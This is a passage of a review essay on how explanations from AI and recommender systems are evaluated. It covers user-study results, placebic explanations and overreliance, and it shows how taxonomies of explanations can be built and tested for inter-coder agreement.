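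More recent work in medicine has some of the same gaps. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) had 274 healthcare papers left after its first rounds of screening, then excluded 84 because they had no user study and another 39 because the researchers had not evaluated the explanation. A paper cited in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) gives a much lower rate of human validation in its title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. The two results are not comparable, because the healthcare review had already screened out papers that showed no sign of a user study.

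None of these reviews reports what share of researchers measure the purpose they name. That share must be lower than the share who run a user study, since some of those studies measure something else.

### Results by purpose

Nunes and Jannach found user studies and sorted the studies' conclusions by purpose. The table counts the entries in their lists, which treat usefulness and ease of use separately from satisfaction.

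| Purpose | Better than no explanation | Better than another explanation | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Persuasiveness | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Satisfaction | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Trust | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Usefulness | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of use | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Education | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
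| Scrutability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debugging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second column inflates the number of positive results, which stands at 53 entries against 18. When researchers compare two explanations and one does better, the better one is listed as a positive result, but the other usually isn't listed as a negative one. The 26 entries in this column show that some explanations are better than others, not that explanations are better than nothing. Some studies also appear several times. One experiment with a robot accounts for three entries in the first column and three under "no difference".

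The first column is more informative. It suggests that explanations usually make a system seem more transparent and often increase trust. Many researchers measured transparency by asking users whether they understood the system, and the answers are evidence only of perceived transparency.

For effectiveness, or whether people decide well, there are as many neutral results as positive ones in comparison with no explanation, though some of the neutral results come from comparisons between explanations. Two of the studies suggest why the results vary. In the robot experiment, explanations helped people decide only when the robot's ability was low. In the study by Ehrlich and colleagues, explanations made no difference overall, but a closer analysis found that they helped only when the system offered the correct recommendation. This second result would be a concern in a hospital, where nurses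 most need help when a warning is wrong.

The two empty rows have different causes. Nunes and Jannach included only explanations for end-users, so they would have left out most studies of engineers looking for faults. Scrutability was within their scope, but none of the studies in their sample had tested it.

Mueller and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people corrected a music recommender by giving it feedback about songs, such as their tempo or the similarity of the artists. This is close to scrutability, since users were telling the system that it was wrong. Participants who received fuller explanations at the start quickly built sound ideas of how the recommender worked, while the others still had not done so after five days. The fuller explanations did not by themselves make people better at correcting the recommender. The people whose understanding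 improved the most could adjust it most efficiently, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have learnt by using it. An explanation can therefore improve users' understanding without achieving the further purpose its designer hoped would follow.

### Satisfaction against promotion

Some purposes of explanations conflict. In four studies by Tintarev and Masthoff, explanations tailored to users' preferences tended to increase satisfaction, sometimes only modestly, but in one study they made users' decisions significantly less effective.

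The earlier paper *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (Bilgic and Mooney, 2005) deliberately contrasted explanations that help people judge how much they will like a book with explanations that make them want it. In its experiment, 34 participants first rated a recommended book after seeing only an explanation, with the title and author hidden. They then read about the book and rated it again. Matching ratings meant the explanation had given an accurate impression, while a higher first rating meant it had oversold the book.

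The experiment compared three explanations: a list of words in the book's description that matched the user's tastes, a list of the user's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation, and a chart of the ratings similar users had given the book. With the first two, the average difference between the ratings was close to zero. With the chart, people overestimated the book by about 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

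A seller who measured only people's interest in the books would have chosen the chart. One study in Nunes and Jannach's tables found a histogram more persuasive than 20 other explanations, while another found that people made better decisions with a different visualisation than with a histogram.

Bilgic and Mooney's experiment was small, and its participants read about the books instead of reading them. The average difference can also be zero even when an explanation misleads everyone, for example if one person overestimates a book by two points and another underestimates it by two. Researchers who use this measure, which became the second most common in the user studies that Nunes and Jannach reviewed, should also report the size of individual errors.

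### Reasons with nothing in them

People who doubt that users read explanations carefully often cite an experiment at a photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested 120 adults who were about to use the copier in a university library in New York. An experimenter asked to go first, in one of three ways:

- With no reason: "May I use the xerox machine?"
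- With an empty reason: the same request, "because I have to make copies".
- With a real reason: the same request, "because I'm in a rush".

The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows the share of people who agreed.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
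| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agreed out of habit to a small request that came with a reason, without considering what the reason was. For a large favour, the empty reason made no difference. The real reason seemed to help, but the effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

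The groups were small. In the first row, 9 of 15 people agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed with an empty one, so the famous result depends on a difference of five people. A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), found in its first study, of 82 people, that compliance depended partly on which reason the experimenter gave, which suggests that people paid some attention to the content. Many who cite the original experiment don't mention these doubts. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counted 1,514 citations and quoted several unsceptical ones.

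Gilpin and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people are satisfied with empty information if it has the form of an explanation. They don't mention the results for large favours. Langer and colleagues also measured whether people agreed to a request, not whether they were satisfied, trusted the experimenter or understood anything. The request came from a person standing beside them, and refusing might have felt rude in a way that ignoring a warning on a screen does not.

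The experiment gives designers a reason to distrust acceptance as a measure, at least when little seems at stake. Deciding whether a patient has heart failure is more like the large favour, where empty reasons had no effect. But a nurse who handles fifty routine warnings in a shift may come to treat each one as a small request.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea on an app that recommended meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the details to work out the mother's calorie and nutrient needs.

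People gave similar trust ratings with the empty and real explanations, and mostly lower ratings with no explanation. Eight of the ten people who saw the empty explanations agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm more understandable, although the text contained nothing about how it worked. This is a good reason not to rely on users' own reports of what they understand.

The explanations may also have changed what people chose. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations took it, but four people in each of the two groups with explanations did. However, both sets of explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and that promise alone could have persuaded people. With only ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance.

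They usefully suggest that future experiments testing whether an explanation's content matters should compare the explanation with an empty one as well as with none. Mueller and colleagues reviewed evaluations of explanations in the same year and found no experiment that used a deliberately poor explanation as a control.

Poor explanations don't always increase trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people a system that classified images and explained each result. When the explanations made little sense to a human, people significantly underestimated the system's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from an AI, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who got plausible explanations that did not reflect how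 the AI had reached its predictions were less likely to follow it than those who got no explanations.

The results may differ because people can notice an odd explanation by looking at the picture or consulting their own taste in songs, whereas users of the diet app had little to check its explanations against. Testing this would require an experiment that gives people the same poor explanations for tasks they can and can't check.

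### Trusted without being trustworthy

Gilpin and colleagues object to treating users' trust as the goal of explanation. A designer who aims for trust may change users' impression of the system without changing the system itself. They compare the result to a "dark pattern", a design that tricks people into doing something that doesn't serve their own goals. Whole organisations are also at risk, because marketing may lead them to trust a product.

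An invented example shows how more trust can produce worse decisions. Of 100 heart-failure warnings, 60 are correct and 40 are false. The nurses first see the warnings alone, then see a similar set with explanations:

| | Warnings alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings accepted | 50 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| False warnings accepted | 20 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| All warnings accepted | 70 | 85 |
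| Right decisions | 70 | 67 |

If a study counted only accepted warnings, the explanations would look successful, although the nurses made three fewer right decisions. The hospital might still prefer the results in the second column, because the nurses dismissed only four real cases instead of ten, and a missed case is worse than an unnecessary call to a doctor. But it could get the same benefit by telling nurses to accept more warnings, because the explanations have not helped them tell correct warnings from false ones.

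Honest information about a system's faults can have a similar effect. Mueller and colleagues quote a 2003 finding by Dzindolet and colleagues that people trusted and relied on an automated aid more once they knew why it might make mistakes, even when this was unwarranted.

Gilpin and colleagues propose something like a nutrition label for explanations, which would state an explanation's intended purpose and score how understandable, accurate, detailed and faithful it is. This would make it harder to present a soothing sentence as an account of the system. But their table of ideal explanations is hard to reconcile with their warning that a system could become trusted without being trustworthy. For people affected by a decision, such as patients, the table lists the purpose as confidence and the ideal level of faithfulness as low. An explanation that builds confidence without describing the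 system accurately could create just that kind of misplaced trust. A simple explanation for a patient may have to leave a lot out, but the label should still require that what remains is true.

### Recent evidence on reliance and accuracy

Language models have made this concern more pressing because they can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made the 301 participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a similar problem in neuroradiology, where GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasons appeared competent and people deferred to its recommendations even when they were wrong. That paper is a critique of explainable AI, so it emphasises failures.

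*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions from an AI. With links to sources, people relied on the correct suggestions and were less inclined to accept the incorrect ones. A likely reason is that a source lets people check a suggestion against something the model didn't write, while an explanation may only give them more of the model's text.

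Other results are more favourable. In the 2026 study of false trust, seeing a model's reasoning helped some people judge its answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites work in which explanations helped people judge their own abilities and decide what to delegate, provided the explanations made clear how the model's reasoning differed from theirs.

The effort and benefit of checking advice may explain why these findings differ. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research showing that explanations prevent people from blindly accepting bad advice only if they make checking it easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it. A nurse who reads that a patient has gained three kilograms can weigh the patient again. If the explanation for a heart failure warning were instead "a complex pattern across six measurements", checking would take far more work, and the nurse would probably either trust the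 warning or ignore it. On this account, designers should include whatever would help readers find out more quickly that the advice was wrong.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends going further and making users check the system's output, for example by asking them why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it. This could reduce careless acceptance, but it would take time on every warning, including correct ones.

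Experiments with older kinds of explanation also conflict. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several studies in which explanations improved accuracy or helped people rely on AI appropriately, and others in which the result depended on the style of explanation. In one, people predicted strangers' incomes. When the AI was right, people predicted more accurately with explanations based on similar examples than with no AI assistance. When it was wrong, explanations based on the stranger's features tended to make people rely on it too much. The first comparison is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because people who saw examples also saw the AI's prediction, and a correct prediction would help without any explanation. Isolating the explanation's effect requires a group that sees only the prediction, as in the study of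 dermatologists.

Accuracy and reliance are also poor evidence of understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports experiments in which incorrect explanations made people's decisions with an AI less accurate, especially if they were not experts. But those people may have trusted the AI less, or followed it at the wrong times, without understanding it any worse. Research that compared technical scores for correctness with people's performance on several image tasks found no clear link. For some sets of images, more correct explanations went with poorer understanding, possibly because they were more complicated. So a technician can't assume that the most correct explanation will teach them the most about the model.

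Most of these experiments were probably too short to show whether people learn when to distrust an explanation. A nurse who eventually finds out which patients had heart failure could gradually notice that warnings based on weight alone are often false. The meta-analysis *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task, and only four of them included AI explanations.

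## How to judge a taxonomy of explanations

An experiment can show that an explanation fails at its purpose, but a taxonomy is harder to test because two people can group the same explanations differently without either making a mistake. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, therefore judge a taxonomy by its usefulness rather than its correctness. They had surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies, mostly in information systems and computer science, and judged that nearly a third relied on the author's intuition. They proposed a procedure to replace intuition, and none of its steps is specific to information systems.

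### A governing characteristic and a point at which to stop

In this procedure, the builder first identifies who will use the taxonomy and what they will do with it, then uses this to choose a "meta-characteristic" from which every property must follow. Nickerson and colleagues give the example of classifying computers for buyers. The properties should include memory and processor speed if the buyers care about processing power, or the interface and the number of applications the machine can run at once if they care about what they can do with it. A builder who skips this step may collect every property that comes to mind in the hope of finding a pattern.

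In the hospital, the governing characteristic might be what an explanation enables a nurse to do. The taxonomy would then include whether the explanation names something the nurse can check, but not the computing power needed to produce it. Schwalbe and Finzel complain that some taxonomies in explainable AI merely supply the chapter structure of a survey. Such a taxonomy may organise the survey well but give a designer little help.

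The builder then works in rounds. One kind of round starts from a sample of objects and groups the features they share, while the other starts from properties the builder has thought of and looks for objects that have them. After each round the builder checks whether to stop. Some of the conditions are objective: the builder has examined all the objects or a representative sample, the last round added, merged or split nothing, and every option has at least one object. The other five require judgement:

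- **Concise:** there are few enough properties to keep in mind. Nickerson and colleagues suggest five to nine as a possible limit.
- **Robust:** there are enough properties to tell apart objects that differ in ways that matter.
- **Comprehensive:** every known object has a place, and no important property is missing.
- **Extendible:** someone can easily add a property or an option when new kinds of object appear.
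- **Explanatory:** an object's place in the taxonomy says something useful about it, without describing every detail.

The first two demands conflict. A taxonomy with only two classes, "text" and "graphics", would be concise, but it would group explanations A, B, C and D together if the hospital displayed them all as sentences.

Nickerson and colleagues tried the method on mobile applications. Their first round covered three applications (voice calls, messaging and television) and produced two properties. By the fifth round they had seven. The sixth round added auctions, distance education and ticketing. None of these required a new property, so they stopped, having classified 15 applications. The stopping point depended heavily on the sample, since one unusual application in the last round would have required another round.

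Nickerson and colleagues' seven properties allow 192 combinations, so most matched no existing application. The researchers saw these gaps as possible openings for new products, such as a private application in which older people report on their health to a group of friends.

Meeting all five demands does not guarantee that a taxonomy is useful. The only sufficient condition Nickerson and colleagues could offer was that other people use the taxonomy, which they admitted was circular. This test is also slow, and people may adopt a taxonomy just because it is familiar.

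### How researchers evaluate taxonomies in practice

*An update for taxonomy designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2022) examined 164 articles on taxonomies in information systems. Researchers built a taxonomy in 160 of them, and 77 per cent of these used the 2013 method. But only 53 per cent stated a clear governing characteristic, and only 22 per cent reported the whole building process transparently.

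Only 56 of the 164 articles evaluated a taxonomy, most often by illustrating it with real objects, for instance by classifying a few. This shows that the taxonomy can hold those objects, but not that anyone benefits from having them sorted. Kundisch and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the scheme is a taxonomy, whether people can apply it, and whether it is useful to its intended users. They recommend answering the last question with help from people who did not help build the taxonomy.

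Researchers also disagree about what to evaluate. In *Criteria as a Prelude for Guiding Taxonomy Evaluation*, Szopinski, Schoormann and Kundisch found 43 different criteria in 54 articles, and about half the criteria appeared only once. Usefulness appeared in 34 articles and reliability in four.

A controlled experiment can test whether a taxonomy meant to support decisions helps people make better ones. In a hospital, for example, every designer in the experiment would choose an explanation for the same nurse, but only half would have the taxonomy. If those designers chose better explanations, that would be much stronger evidence for the taxonomy than a few classified examples. The experimenters would still have to try the explanations on nurses to find out which were better.

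### Exactly one option per property

Under Nickerson and colleagues' definition, each property must have at least two options, which must be mutually exclusive (no object has more than one) and collectively exhaustive (every object has at least one). Of the 160 articles in which researchers built a taxonomy, only 48 per cent made clear whether the options were exclusive, and only 37 per cent whether they were exhaustive.

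A builder can make any property exhaustive by adding the option "other". For example, explanation D, the record of past warnings, fits none of Southwick's three types of content, but it would fit under "other". However, a designer would learn almost nothing about D from that label, and if many explanations were classified as "other", the builder would need a new option.

Categories based on purpose are harder to make mutually exclusive. Explanation A, for example, can both help a nurse check a warning and alert a technician to a faulty sensor. Defining the purposes more carefully will not solve this, because the same explanation can still serve more than one.

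One fix is to record only the main purpose. This makes the categories exclusive again, but a technician who searched the taxonomy for explanations that reveal faults would miss explanation A. Another fix is to add combined options, as Lacave and Díez do for expressions of probability, which can be numeric, linguistic or both. That works for two options, but Nunes and Jannach's nine purposes would need 511 options to cover each purpose and every combination.

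The most practical fix is to let an explanation have several purposes by replacing the single property "purpose" with nine yes-or-no properties, such as "Is it meant to teach?" Each question has exactly one answer, so the taxonomy meets the definition again. But these nine properties use up the suggested limit, leaving no room for content, audience or form.

Using more yes-or-no questions to classify an explanation gives people more chances to disagree. If two people agree on each of nine questions 95 per cent of the time, and agreement on each question is independent of the others, they would agree on all nine answers for only about 63 per cent of the explanations (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63).

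An easier fix for content categories is to classify each component of a display separately, as Nunes and Jannach do. This doesn't help with purpose categories, because a single sentence can have several purposes.

Some builders accept overlapping categories. Szopinski and colleagues cite a taxonomy of smart devices whose builders gave up exclusivity to make it more readable. Kundisch and colleagues allow such exceptions if the builder justifies them for each property, which is easy to do when the property is purpose.

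### Whether two people sort explanations the same way

A taxonomy can meet the formal definition and still be too vague to apply consistently. To check, researchers ask two people, called coders, to classify the same objects separately. Suppose two coders sort 100 explanations as either traces or justifications:

| | Second coder: trace | Second coder: justification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: trace | 40 | 15 | 55 |
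| First coder: justification | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 75 of the 100, so observed agreement is 0.75. Some of this could be luck. If each coder had assigned labels at random but kept the same totals, they would both have said "trace" for 0.55 × 0.50 of the explanations and both "justification" for 0.45 × 0.50, which gives a chance agreement of 0.50. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

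(0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

The coders' agreement therefore exceeded chance by half of the maximum possible amount. Kappa measures agreement, not correctness, so two coders who misunderstood the categories in the same way could have a kappa of 1 even though their labels were wrong.

Whether 0.50 is good enough depends on the scale. On the commonly used Landis and Koch scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) uses a stricter scale for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that is also about 0.50 here. On that scale, anything below 0.67 is low.

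A designer who randomly picked an explanation that the first coder had called a trace would have a 27 per cent chance (15 of 55) of picking one that the second coder had called a justification. A survey that reported only totals would hide this disagreement, because the coders counted similar numbers of justifications (45 and 50).

Kappa also depends on how common each option is. Suppose both coders had labelled 90 explanations as traces and agreed on 90 of the 100 overall. Chance agreement would then be 0.82, and kappa would fall to 0.44 even though the coders agreed more often. Similarly, when Szopinski and colleagues recorded evaluation criteria in their own coding, they agreed 92 per cent of the time, but the figure corrected for chance was 0.62.

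A low kappa does not show why the coders disagreed. They may have been careless, the instructions may have been vague, or some explanations may belong to both types. For example, "The dose is lower because surgery increases sensitivity to digitalis" could both report a step in the program's reasoning and give a medical reason for it. If most of the 25 disputed explanations were like this, it would be better to let the coders choose both types than to train them further, which would only teach them to make the same arbitrary choice.

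### Published agreement figures

Few such figures exist for taxonomies of explanations. Nunes and Jannach's procedure could not produce one, because the second researcher gave an opinion only on borderline cases. The closest evidence comes from related fields.

In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) classified what users want explained. They asked 84 people about the software they had used most recently and found 315 needs for explanation, which they sorted into five categories: system behaviour, interaction, domain knowledge, privacy and security, and the user interface. Agreement between two coders was good, with a kappa of 0.77 for the categories and 0.76 for the 11 subcategories, but the coders had helped to develop the categories.

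*How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues, 2026) then applied the same taxonomy to new material. Thirteen employees of an electricity grid company read step-by-step descriptions of two programs and noted anything they wanted explained. Two coders agreed on 76 per cent of the labels, with a kappa of 0.72.

This version of kappa, by Brennan and Prediger, treats every label as equally likely by chance. With five categories plus "no need", chance agreement is one in six, so 76 per cent is more impressive than it would be with two options. Agreement was highest for privacy and security, at 88 per cent, and zero for the user interface, which rarely came up. Three of the researchers also worked on the original taxonomy, so an outside group might agree less.

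Coders can also disagree about what belongs in a taxonomy at all. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023), one coder read 1,730 reviews and identified 130 that seemed to express a need for explanation. Two new coders checked those 130 and rejected 48. A score for agreement on categories would not reflect this disagreement if it covered only the reviews that everyone had accepted.

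*Emerging categories in scientific explanations* (2025), the study closest to a test of explanation types, had 120 people sort explanatory sentences from scientific writing into categories such as causation, mechanistic causation and correlation. They often disagreed about similar categories, so the researchers merged the categories into three, and average agreement rose to an alpha of 0.667. The merged categories are easier to apply but no longer separate a statement that smoking causes cancer from an account of how it does so. A medical student needs the account, while a doctor explaining the risk to a patient may need only the statement.

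*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a much worse result for a scheme that sorts interventions by type, such as providing data or defining a concept. Two people labelled 120 items, and their kappa was only 0.23 even after excluding items that either had marked "none". One used the label "synthesis and reframing" 16 times and the other 36 times. The paper attributes the low agreement to the scheme as its researchers had implemented it, and notes that an automatic classifier cannot be more reliable than the scheme it applies. The same would be true of a language model that sorts explanations into types.

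### Two taxonomies against the standards

Lacave and Díez started their taxonomy from a definition of explaining, and Nunes and Jannach started theirs from a large set of papers. Both predate the widespread use of language models.

| Standard | Lacave and Díez | Nunes and Jannach |
|---|---|---|
| Governing characteristic | What it takes to explain something to someone | What a designer of an advice-giving system should consider |
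| Exclusive options | Mostly, with a few acknowledged exceptions | Not for purpose or content |
| Concise | Ten properties with 27 options | Eight main properties, but 17 kinds of content |
| Robust | May not separate A from C | Separates A, B and D by content |
| Comprehensive | No clear place for D | No obvious label for C |
| Extendible | Derks and de Waal added a fourth focus | A designer can add labels for new content |
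| Explanatory | Links its properties to the conditions for explaining well | Links purposes to the provider's goals |

Each taxonomy handles one of the hospital's four explanations poorly. Lacave and Díez would class both A (the three measurements) and C (the oxygen reading that would cancel the warning) as explanations of reasoning that aim at comprehension. Their list of options leaves out the distinction their text makes for hypothetical cases, so a designer who used only the list could miss the difference between A and C. Nunes and Jannach have a label for D because some of the systems they reviewed displayed their past performance, an option that a definition of explaining would be unlikely to suggest.

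Building from papers also makes it easy to ensure that every option has an object, since the labels come from real explanations. But the result depends on which papers the builders include. For example, adding a property for the reader's role to Nunes and Jannach's taxonomy would mean reading papers they had excluded. A builder who starts from Lacave and Díez's definition, which covers any reader, can add an option before anyone has built an example of it. Kundisch and colleagues accept such empty options if the builder states them clearly.

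How well each taxonomy meets the first standard depends on its intended use. Lacave and Díez wanted a framework for reviewing methods, and a reviewer can find most of their properties in a method's description. Nunes and Jannach wrote for designers, who need to know an explanation's purpose. Their taxonomy is the better starting point for the hospital, although the designer would have to add the nurse's knowledge and an option for counterfactuals.

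Coders would probably agree more often using Lacave and Díez's taxonomy than Nunes and Jannach's. Coders can see whether an explanation uses text or graphics, but Nunes and Jannach often had to infer an explanation's purpose from a few sentences in a paper. Comparing the two taxonomies by average kappa alone might therefore favor the one that leaves out purpose. It would be fairer to report agreement for each property separately and to ask the designers what their explanations were for.
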